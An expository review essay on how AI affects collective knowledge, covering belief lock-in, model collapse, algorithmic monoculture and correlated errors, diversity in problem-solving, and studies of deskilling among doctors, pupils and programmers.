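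People in the model also never ask where a belief came from. A minority member who hears the same figure from two friends and an AI counts three opinions, even if all three trace back to one source. People who allowed for this would be harder to mislead, but even people who weigh evidence more carefully can go wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models users who keep receiving fresh evidence and give more weight to beliefs with more evidence behind them. The users' only mistake is to treat the AI as an independent source when it has been learning from them. The AI makes the same mistake about the users, so each side repeatedly counts the other's evidence.

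In their model, false beliefs become permanent when

(number of users) × (AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI) > 1,

where a trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

The number of suppliers can matter here, unlike in the models discussed so far. If 100 users were split evenly among ten AI systems that each learned only from their own users, trust would have to exceed about 0.32 before false beliefs became permanent. This protection would disappear if each system gave each user ten times the weight because it had fewer users, or if all ten trained on the same public web.

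Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates when the service switched to a newer version. For the most active 1 per cent of users, six measures all indicated a loss of variety after the switches, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5.

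A new version of the AI may attract different tasks, so a change on the day of a switch doesn't show that it was returning users' own beliefs to them. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

### Retraining on AI-shaped data

AI companies worry about a related loop, in which models train on text that other models wrote. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a model trained only on such synthetic data will inevitably deteriorate, and that recovery afterwards is nearly impossible. Keeping enough human-made data in the training data prevents this.

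Estimates of how much synthetic data is enough to harm a model differ widely. In the experiments in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), models kept their performance over one to three rounds of training when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was synthetic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that as little as 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can stop benefiting from extra data without getting worse. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) cites work showing that, in some settings, models stay stable even as the share of real data falls towards zero, provided that developers never discard the real data.

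Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that whether such filtering improves a simple statistical model in the short run depends partly on the checker's bias.

These studies mostly follow one model that learns from itself. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, consider many models that learn from one another. They draw an arrow from each model or data source to every model that trains on its output. A source that never changes, such as a fixed body of human data, is stable. They say a model collapses if its error grows without limit compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. Their main result is that a model eventually collapses if no chain of arrows reaches it from a stable source, or if it learns, even indirectly,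 from a model that no such chain reaches.

If three companies train their models only on one another's output, and a fourth uses mostly human data plus a little output from one of the three, all four models collapse. The fourth company's human data only delays its collapse. But a model trained entirely on another model's output is safe if that other model learns only from stable sources. Having four companies therefore offers no protection by itself, and one company with a clean supply of data would do better. However, the result applies to endless rounds of retraining, and the proofs cover fairly simple statistical models, so it doesn't show when real systems would fail.

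Wu and colleagues' remedy needs a source that AI doesn't influence. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that human behaviour may no longer qualify, because AI shapes what people think and do before anyone records it as human data. Filtering out AI-written text wouldn't remove this influence, since it also affects what people write themselves. In the aggregator model, everyone relies on the AI to some degree, so no human source is free of its influence once it is introduced. Measurements of the physical world, such as water samples from the wells, would still qualify.

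### One owner can run many local systems

Acemoglu and colleagues use "single" to mean one design that applies the same training weights to every topic, whoever owns it. In their equations, fifty companies that trained on the same data with the same weights and speed would produce identical outputs, and people would learn as much as from one company. Breaking up a dominant supplier would therefore change nothing unless the new companies trained differently.

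One company could also get the benefits of local aggregators. In the two-topic example, suppose a single system learned about each group's topic only from that group. With everyone's reliance at 0.5, the gaps would be 0.066 on the majority's topic and 0.208 on the minority's. That beats the two local aggregators, because people outside the informed group rely on the single system more. In the paper, local systems have an advantage because their training data matches the topic, and a large company can match it too if it knows who the experts are and has their data. This would be fairly cheap, since adapting a model to a particular trade costs much less than training a new one.

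A large company may not want to, however. A hospital association that runs its own model has a strong interest in getting local medicine right, while a global supplier may not notice that a small region's data is missing. One owner can also change the price or training policy of all its local models at once. *The social consequences of AI delegation* lists provider concentration as only one of several conditions that determine how similar AI will make people's decisions. Others include how similar the models' outputs are, how far they adapt to each user, and how often people act on their advice.

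The paper compares a world of local aggregators with one in which a global system has replaced them. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the case where people use both to future work. Most people today probably do use both, consulting a general-purpose assistant alongside colleagues, trade journals and forums. For them, the result is a warning against letting the local sources disappear.

### A federated design

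Federated designs aim to connect local knowledge without collecting it in one place. The data stays with its owners, and a central service only helps them find and reach one another. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes such a system for use inside companies.

Hivemind builds on AI assistants that record what their users worked on and why they made certain choices. Two colleagues first agree on which subjects to share. Suppose Alice is having trouble with a login system and asks her assistant for help. The assistant sends an encrypted question to Bob's, which searches the notes it kept when Bob solved the same problem three months ago. Alice gets Bob's reasoning, credited to him, without interrupting him. A central server passes the messages along but can't read them. It stores only the sharing agreements, the encryption keys, and a list of the different names teams use for the same thing.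 If Bob's assistant has no answer, it can point to a colleague of his who may have one.

Hivemind would avoid some of the aggregator model's problems because it passes on one person's notes instead of blending everybody's beliefs. No developer has to choose a training weight, and the name on each answer lets Alice notice when two answers come from Bob. But the notes cover only what came up while Bob was working with an AI, which may already have shaped his reasoning. Every assistant in the company could also run on the same supplier's model, so distributing the knowledge would not reduce provider concentration.

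Sundaresan keeps the server from reading the notes on the hypothesis that employees share less when their employer can see everything they contribute. The evidence is mixed. Sundaresan cites a study of military officers in which close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing, and another in which monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more sharing.

Sundaresan acknowledges that a central database also has advantages. It works when Bob's computer is off, new employees can search it on their first day, and auditors can inspect it. Sundaresan says firms in heavily regulated industries may be better off with one. Hivemind also can't stop Alice from copying what Bob shares, or show her whether it is correct.

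Hivemind is still a prototype. Sundaresan ran nine scripted tests on one computer with three invented users, and all nine passed. In one, a question about a "pharmaceutical compound registry" retrieved notes that another team had filed under "drug-discovery". The tests involved no real employees and no rival system for comparison, so they show that the software works as designed but not whether anyone would learn more by using it.

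Hivemind also does not help strangers share what they know. Two people have to agree to connect before either can search the other's notes, and the server keeps no public list of people or topics. A hundred colleagues who all wanted direct access to one another would need 4,950 separate agreements, although referrals would reduce that number. The brewery engineer had never met the woman whose forum post helped him, so Hivemind would not have led him to her fix.

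## Shared errors and fewer approaches

Independent opinions are useful partly because people who form them tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three judges independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. All three are right in 51 per cent of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in 38 per cent (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right 99 per cent of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in the 18th century that if people are each right more often than not and err independently, the probability that their majority is right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

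If every judge adopts the same AI system, which is right 90 per cent of the time, each judge becomes more accurate. A panel of three does as well as before, but the accuracy of a panel of eleven falls from 99 to 90 per cent because all eleven now cast the same vote.

This loss depends on the judges having been independent. Suppose instead that they all get the same tenth of the questions wrong, and answer the rest independently with 89 per cent accuracy. Each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of eleven is right only 90 per cent of the time, and a thousand judges would do no better. The panel would then lose nothing by adopting the AI. Mistakes that different people or systems tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and people make them too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that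 hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

### How a better tool can make everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field is planted with the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

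Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared tool that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate tool that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if neither used it.

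This example uses one of their ranking models with invented numbers. In the model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to any firm. The factor is 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and 0.46 for the tool's. A firm's own ranking therefore puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the tool's does so 60 per cent of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

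| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the tool | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by using the tool whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 61.8 each. If both had kept their own rankings, they would have got 62.1 each. The shared list wrongly puts the best candidate last 12.7 per cent of the time, and then neither firm hires her. With separate rankings, she goes unhired 11.6 per cent of the time, because the second firm may spot her when the first has missed her.

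Kleinberg and Raghavan also illustrate this with a committee that wants to hire two people. The committee could take the top two names from one ranking, or take the first name and meet the next day to make a new ranking of the remaining candidates. Under their first condition, the committee should meet again.

The loss in the example is small, and it occurs only if the tool puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. In that range, both firms adopt the tool and end up worse off. Only one firm would adopt a slightly worse tool, and a slightly better one would help both.

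Later work has mostly found modest harm. Hedden and Raghavan (the same Raghavan) report a proof that, if firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, their choices can at worst halve the total value of the people hired, and usually reduce it much less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk in the hiring market it models. Firms can reduce the loss further by considering their rivals when they use the shared ranking. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Baek, Bastani and Chen model firms that waste interviews by pursuing the same applicants, and find that welfare can improve drastically when firms stop simply following the algorithm.

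### Who gains from a shared ranking

With many firms, the advantage of separate judgements can be much larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each firm scores applicants by their true value plus a random error. The error is the same for all firms under monoculture and separate for each firm otherwise. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that fills all the jobs.

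If each firm judges separately, an applicant gets a job if at least one firm scores her above the cutoff, so only her highest score matters. With many firms, almost everybody gets one lucky score, but a strong applicant's highest score is nearly always higher than a weak applicant's. Peng and Garg prove that, as the number of firms grows, the firms together hire almost only the best applicants, even if each firm's judgement is poor.

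The proof requires that very large errors be rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan note Peng and Garg's later result that when errors are occasionally enormous, an applicant's highest score gives no information about the applicant. With enough firms, the market then hires no better than a lottery would.

Employers therefore usually lose from a shared algorithm, but applicants gain on average. An applicant whom the algorithm rates highly gets offers from every firm and takes her first choice. The number of people without jobs doesn't change, because the number of jobs is the same. Those who lose are strong applicants whom the algorithm underrates. They would almost certainly have found a job if the firms had judged separately, but their places go to weaker applicants whom the algorithm overrates.

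People who can't afford many applications also do relatively well under a shared algorithm. When firms judge separately, each application is another chance of being accepted, which favours people who can apply widely. Peng and Garg point out that American students who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions by having 20 AI models rate real CVs for real job descriptions. In the simulated market, applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if all firms used the same model. Employers did worst when they all used a single randomly chosen model and best when each used the newest model from one of several companies, even though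 the newest models made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen ones. In that test, having accurate models mattered more than having varied ones.

The same experiment shows why critics worry about applicants whom every firm rejects. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random and interviewed the top quarter, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job. Real firms would also go further down their lists when several wanted the same people, which the simulated firms didn't do.

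A single system can also contain variety. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates and compared three arrangements. Separate scores from each firm produced better hires than one shared score, but a shared score that averaged all the firms' separate scores did best. The average drew on the same information as the separate scores, but used all of it in every decision. In practice, somebody would have to collect the judgement of every hiring manager, which removes much of the reason for buying an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan think competition helps because a firm that finds information its rivals lack can hire the good people they overlook.

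### How alike the models are

All of these results depend on how similar the errors of different AI models are. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Across 349 models and a harder set of questions, usually with ten options, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

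Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Two students who have never met will both fail the hardest question in an exam, and both may choose the same tempting wrong answer. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom worked on the original study, reanalysed the same data, accounting for how difficult each answer option was. Most of the extra agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

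Jo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the reanalysis. They had to infer how hard a question was from how many models got it wrong, so a question in a blind spot that all the models share looks hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed to err independently, but the similarity between them showed up when other companies' models were added. On the larger set, some shared error remained, and the models formed groups that matched their developers and model families better than their skills.

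The cause of the agreement hardly matters to somebody who wants a second opinion, but it affects the remedy. Different training data could fill a gap that the models share, as with the rare tumour in the hospital example, but would help little if the cases are hard to judge.

Shared errors can weaken majority voting among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so correlated errors may not explain the whole gap. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

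Statisticians sum up the effect of correlation in one number. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters would. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so they were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2 per cent).

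Models from different companies may be almost as alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events already settled on the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula, the three are worth about 1.2 forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3), and adding more models this alike could never raise the figure above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

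That correlation probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning is. Spiro measures an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If two excellent forecasters both correctly give an event a 70 per cent chance, their errors will be identical but due only to chance. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those come from other research, and a fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same questions. The models were also at least two generations older than those on sale in late 2026. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, so newer models may be more alike.

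Spiro also tested whether these errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and checked whether the average human forecast had moved towards the models' predictions. It had, but only about as much as one would expect from people learning more about the event. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. The later forecast was the first one after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and few forecasters can have relied on it. The forecasters were also Metaculus users, who are better at forecasting than most people. They scored 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161, where lower is better.

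Before ChatGPT, people already overestimated the chances of some kinds of event in much the same pattern as the models. This comparison rests on only five categories of question, but it fits Spiro's suggestion that the models learned human biases from what people wrote. If so, when a person asks an AI to check her view, the AI may confirm her own bias.

Other evidence suggests less uniformity. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were clearly similar, but that it was rare for every model to reject the same person. Even a single model's predictions changed somewhat when they reworded the request. The difference from the 20 per cent in the CV experiment may come from the tasks, since each firm in that experiment let through only a quarter of applicants.

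### Whether more suppliers would bring more variety

More suppliers would bring some variety, but much less than their number suggests. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company shared their mistakes only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. On the 71-model set, accuracy mattered more than ownership. Spiro suggests that models are similar because developers train on much of the same public web, use similar methods to make models helpful, and, in nearly all cases, build on the same basic design. A regulator would change none of these conditions by splitting one large developer into three.

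Models can be more varied without being less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions about individual people. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, so someone would probably have to aim for variety, for example by using data that other developers don't have. Customers usually choose models by accuracy, so developers have little reason to spend money on making theirs different. A hospital could reasonably want a second model with unusual errors even if it scored slightly lower, but the hospital would need to know what those errors were. Kim and colleagues suggest that organisations that publish model rankings should also publish how often models fail together, since they already have the data.

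Breaking up suppliers is therefore a weak remedy for shared errors. Keeping some human judgements separate from AI would reduce them more, if people make different mistakes from the models.

### Searching for a solution

Voting chooses between answers that somebody has already proposed. Variety may be more valuable when nobody has found a good answer yet and people can recognise an improvement. In the Colombian law test, a lawyer who could check each proposed answer could have scored 98.4 per cent using all 15 models, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. People can often check answers in this way for computer code and mathematical proofs, because testing a solution is easier than finding one.

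The best-known argument for variety in search is *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). They simulated people looking for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100. Each person's method is three different step lengths between 1 and 12, tried in a fixed order, which gives 1,320 possible methods. Someone with the method (2, 5, 9) looks two places ahead and moves there if the number is higher, then does the same with five places and nine, and repeats this until none of the three steps helps. In a team, each member starts where the last one got stuck, and the team stops when nobody can find a higher number.

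Hong and Page compared a team of the ten problem-solvers who did best alone with a team of ten chosen at random. The random team scored about 94.5 on average and the team of the best about 92.6. The best problem-solvers tended to use similar methods, so they got stuck in the same places.

They also proved that a random team beats a team of the best individuals if the teams are large enough and their members come from a big enough crowd. The theorem assumes that nobody can always find the best solution alone, that wherever one person gets stuck somebody else can find an improvement, and that one method is better than all the others. As the crowd grows, the top performers all end up using that single best method, so they get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team will contain nearly every method, so when one member gets stuck, another can find an improvement.

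The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised Hong and Page's theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem as published needed an extra assumption. Her main objection was that even the corrected version has little content, because it assumes that somebody can always improve on a stuck solution and concludes that a team containing such people will succeed. She also argued that the simulation showed a benefit of randomness, not diversity.

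Later simulations answered part of her criticism and strengthened another part. The philosopher Daniel Singer found in 2019 that teams chosen to be as diverse as possible did even better than random ones, so randomness alone didn't explain the random teams' success. But in the same year he, Patrick Grim and others found that Hong and Page's result depended on the numbers round the ring being random. On a smoother ring, where nearby places have similar values, a method that works well on one problem also works well on the next, and teams of the best individuals often did better than random teams. Expertise usually helps with real problems, so the case for variety is weaker in ordinary engineering than on Hong and Page's ring.

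The part of the argument about copies still holds because it doesn't depend on the disputed assumptions. If a thousand engineers ask the same model for help with a fault and it fails, most of them will get stuck in the same place. But a model can suggest several solutions if people ask for them or describe their situations differently, so people who use the same model may still try different approaches.

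### When sharing results too quickly hides the better option

A community can also lose variety because everybody sees the same results at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), where scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know it. Each scientist uses the method she thinks is better, shares her results with her contacts and updates her beliefs. If the new method's early results are poor by chance and everybody hears about them, everybody drops it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

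Suppose the old treatment cures half of patients and the new one cures 60 per cent. Three clinics each try the new one on ten patients, and a clinic abandons it if fewer than half recover.

- If the clinics pool their 30 patients before deciding, fewer than half recover 9.7 per cent of the time, and all three clinics abandon the better treatment.
- If each clinic decides alone, each abandons it 16.6 per cent of the time, but all three do so only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.166³).

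Separation has a drawback, since 42 per cent of the time at least one clinic gives up the better treatment and keeps using the worse one until it hears from the others. Zollman found the same pattern in his simulations, where scientists with fewer contacts settled on the truth more often but took longer.

He later used the history of stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

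Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the effect appears in only a small part of the cases the model covers. It arises when the question is difficult, with two nearly equal methods, small studies and few scientists. Otherwise, well-connected scientists are as reliable as less connected ones, and faster. In the clinic example, if the new treatment cured 80 per cent of patients, even a single clinic would wrongly abandon it only 0.6 per cent of the time, so there would be little reason to keep the clinics apart.

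Hedden and Raghavan apply the same idea to AI systems that always recommend what looks best so far. In their model, 1,000 people choose, one at a time, between two options. Under monoculture, they form a single pool, and each choice takes account of all earlier results. Otherwise, they are split into separate groups that learn only from their own members. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the single pool is more likely to end up mistaken about which option is better. They consider this perhaps the most convincing objection to monoculture.

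They also list ways to avoid the problem. An algorithm can deliberately try uncertain options, as Google and Netflix do. A few users who ignore the recommendation, or who have unusual tastes, may explore enough for everybody. A hiring platform has to try lower-ranked people anyway, because firms can't all hire the same person. In simulated hiring, separate firms still did better than firms sharing one equally good algorithm. An algorithm that started with all the firms' information did best, and by the end it had learned roughly as well as the separate firms.

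These results conflict with the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which a larger pool always helps. People in that model learn about the general state of the world as a by-product of any effort, so an unlucky result cannot stop evidence from arriving. In Zollman's model, people learn about an option only by trying it. Pooling is therefore safest for questions on which evidence keeps arriving whatever people do, such as the weather, and riskier for treatments or research programmes that people may stop trying. For these, separate research groups or the local aggregators of the previous section may be worth some duplicated work.

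### Whether AI has narrowed what people try

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint whose revised version *Nature* accepted, is the largest study of research topics. It covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, and uses a language model trained to identify those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

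Hao and colleagues then placed each paper on a map, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how much of the map equal-sized samples covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that people were working on the same popular result without building on each other's work. The narrowing appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. It seems to come mainly from the availability of data, since AI is easiest to use where data is plentiful.

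Hao and colleagues say in their abstract that AI shrinks the range of topics studied, but they compare papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI, so the rest of science could have kept its full range. The narrowing would be worrying if AI papers replaced other work, which becomes more likely as more scientists adopt tools that help their careers. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences. Most of the period they studied came before chatbots, when AI in science usually meant methods for finding patterns in data. Their early results for the years since 2023 point the same way, but a language model that helps with writing or reading could affect the choice of topics quite differently.

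In fiction, an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, did establish cause. They had 293 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers rated stories from the last group as about 8 per cent more novel than those written alone, and the least creative writers gained most. But stories written with AI ideas were more like one another, so readers as a group got a narrower set.

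The experiment used a 2023 model and a task with no right answer, but later research on other models suggests the problem isn't specific to GPT-4. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that models' output was much narrower than the data they learned from. A model might write only positive reviews of a book that had divided its readers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, compared different models on creative tasks and found that their answers resembled one another far more than people's did. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models playing simple games made much more similar choices than people did, even when they gained nothing by agreeing.

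Less varied output can be useful. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran also found that models wrote efficient code more often than the programmers whose code they were trained on. Losing the variety of slower programs would probably matter little, unless one of them contained the start of a better idea.

The clearest evidence that AI can widen what people try comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Quality had hardly changed for decades and then rose after AlphaGo. Players also more often made moves that nobody had recorded before, and these moves were more likely to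 be good than earlier new moves had been.

Two differences between Go and story writing probably explain the contrast. AlphaGo's successors learned by playing against themselves, so they could find moves outside the human record, whereas a language model learns mostly from what people have written. Go players can also test a new move quickly by playing it out against a program, while writers have no such test for a plot. AI is therefore more likely to widen the search in fields where it can try things and get a clear result. But the Go study compares each move with past moves, not with what other players were doing at the time. If professionals all learned the same new openings from the same few programs, their games could have become more alike even as they became more novel.

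## What has been measured: skills, training and public knowledge

Professional Go players study with AI programs but play their matches without them, so their games show whether they are getting better or worse. In most jobs, the AI is available all day, and a loss of skill can go unnoticed until the AI is absent or wrong. To detect such a loss, researchers need to observe people working without AI after they have been using it.

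### Doctors with the AI switched off

In an AI-assisted colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI tool marks anything suspicious on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

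Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on some dates but not on others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 28 years of experience.

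However, the patients changed over the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the detection rate, since doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 per cent of younger ones. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may have hurried.

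Another figure in the study suggests that something besides skill changed. On days when the tool was on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than the 28.4 per cent from before the tool arrived. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas or shorter examinations, which seems at least as likely as the doctors losing more skill than the AI could make up for. The average number of advanced (more dangerous) adenomas found hardly changed.

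*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill. Two studies that bear on the question found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

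| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. Neither group's detection rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from 24 per cent lower odds to 12 per cent higher, so a modest loss remains possible, though probably not one as large as in Poland. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because they had about 17 months more practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

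Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, because they were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured them. A Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, casts doubt on that explanation. Their hospital put the tool in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors worked both with and without it. Detection without the tool did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that it covered a single hospital and no beginners, and that the research team included the tool's developers.

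Outside colonoscopy, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded after early gains in productivity, but gives no figure for the loss. Colonoscopy has good figures, but the case for lasting skill loss there rests on one short study with a changing group of patients. Colonoscopy tools also only point things out on the screen, while the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. An assistant that can do the whole task leaves its user much less to practise.

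### Learners who can get the answer

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI assistants on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). During maths practice, one group had only their textbook and notes, a second had an assistant that worked like ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor built on the same model, which teachers had set up to give hints and not solutions. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Pupils with the ordinary assistant did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* also reports. Pupils with the tutor did 127 per cent better than the textbook group in practice and about as well in the exam.

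The tutor prevented the harm, but pupils who used it didn't end up knowing more than those who had a textbook. The experiment covered four sessions at one school, and pupils took the exam straight after practice, so it didn't measure whether the difference lasted. It also measured how much new material pupils learned, whereas the colonoscopy studies tested whether experts lost skills they already had.

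Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among working programmers. They asked 52 people to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and let a random half use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards everybody took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026), with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. People need that skill to check AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

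Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 19.5 min | 39% |
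| Began alone and handed over more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 31 min | 24% |

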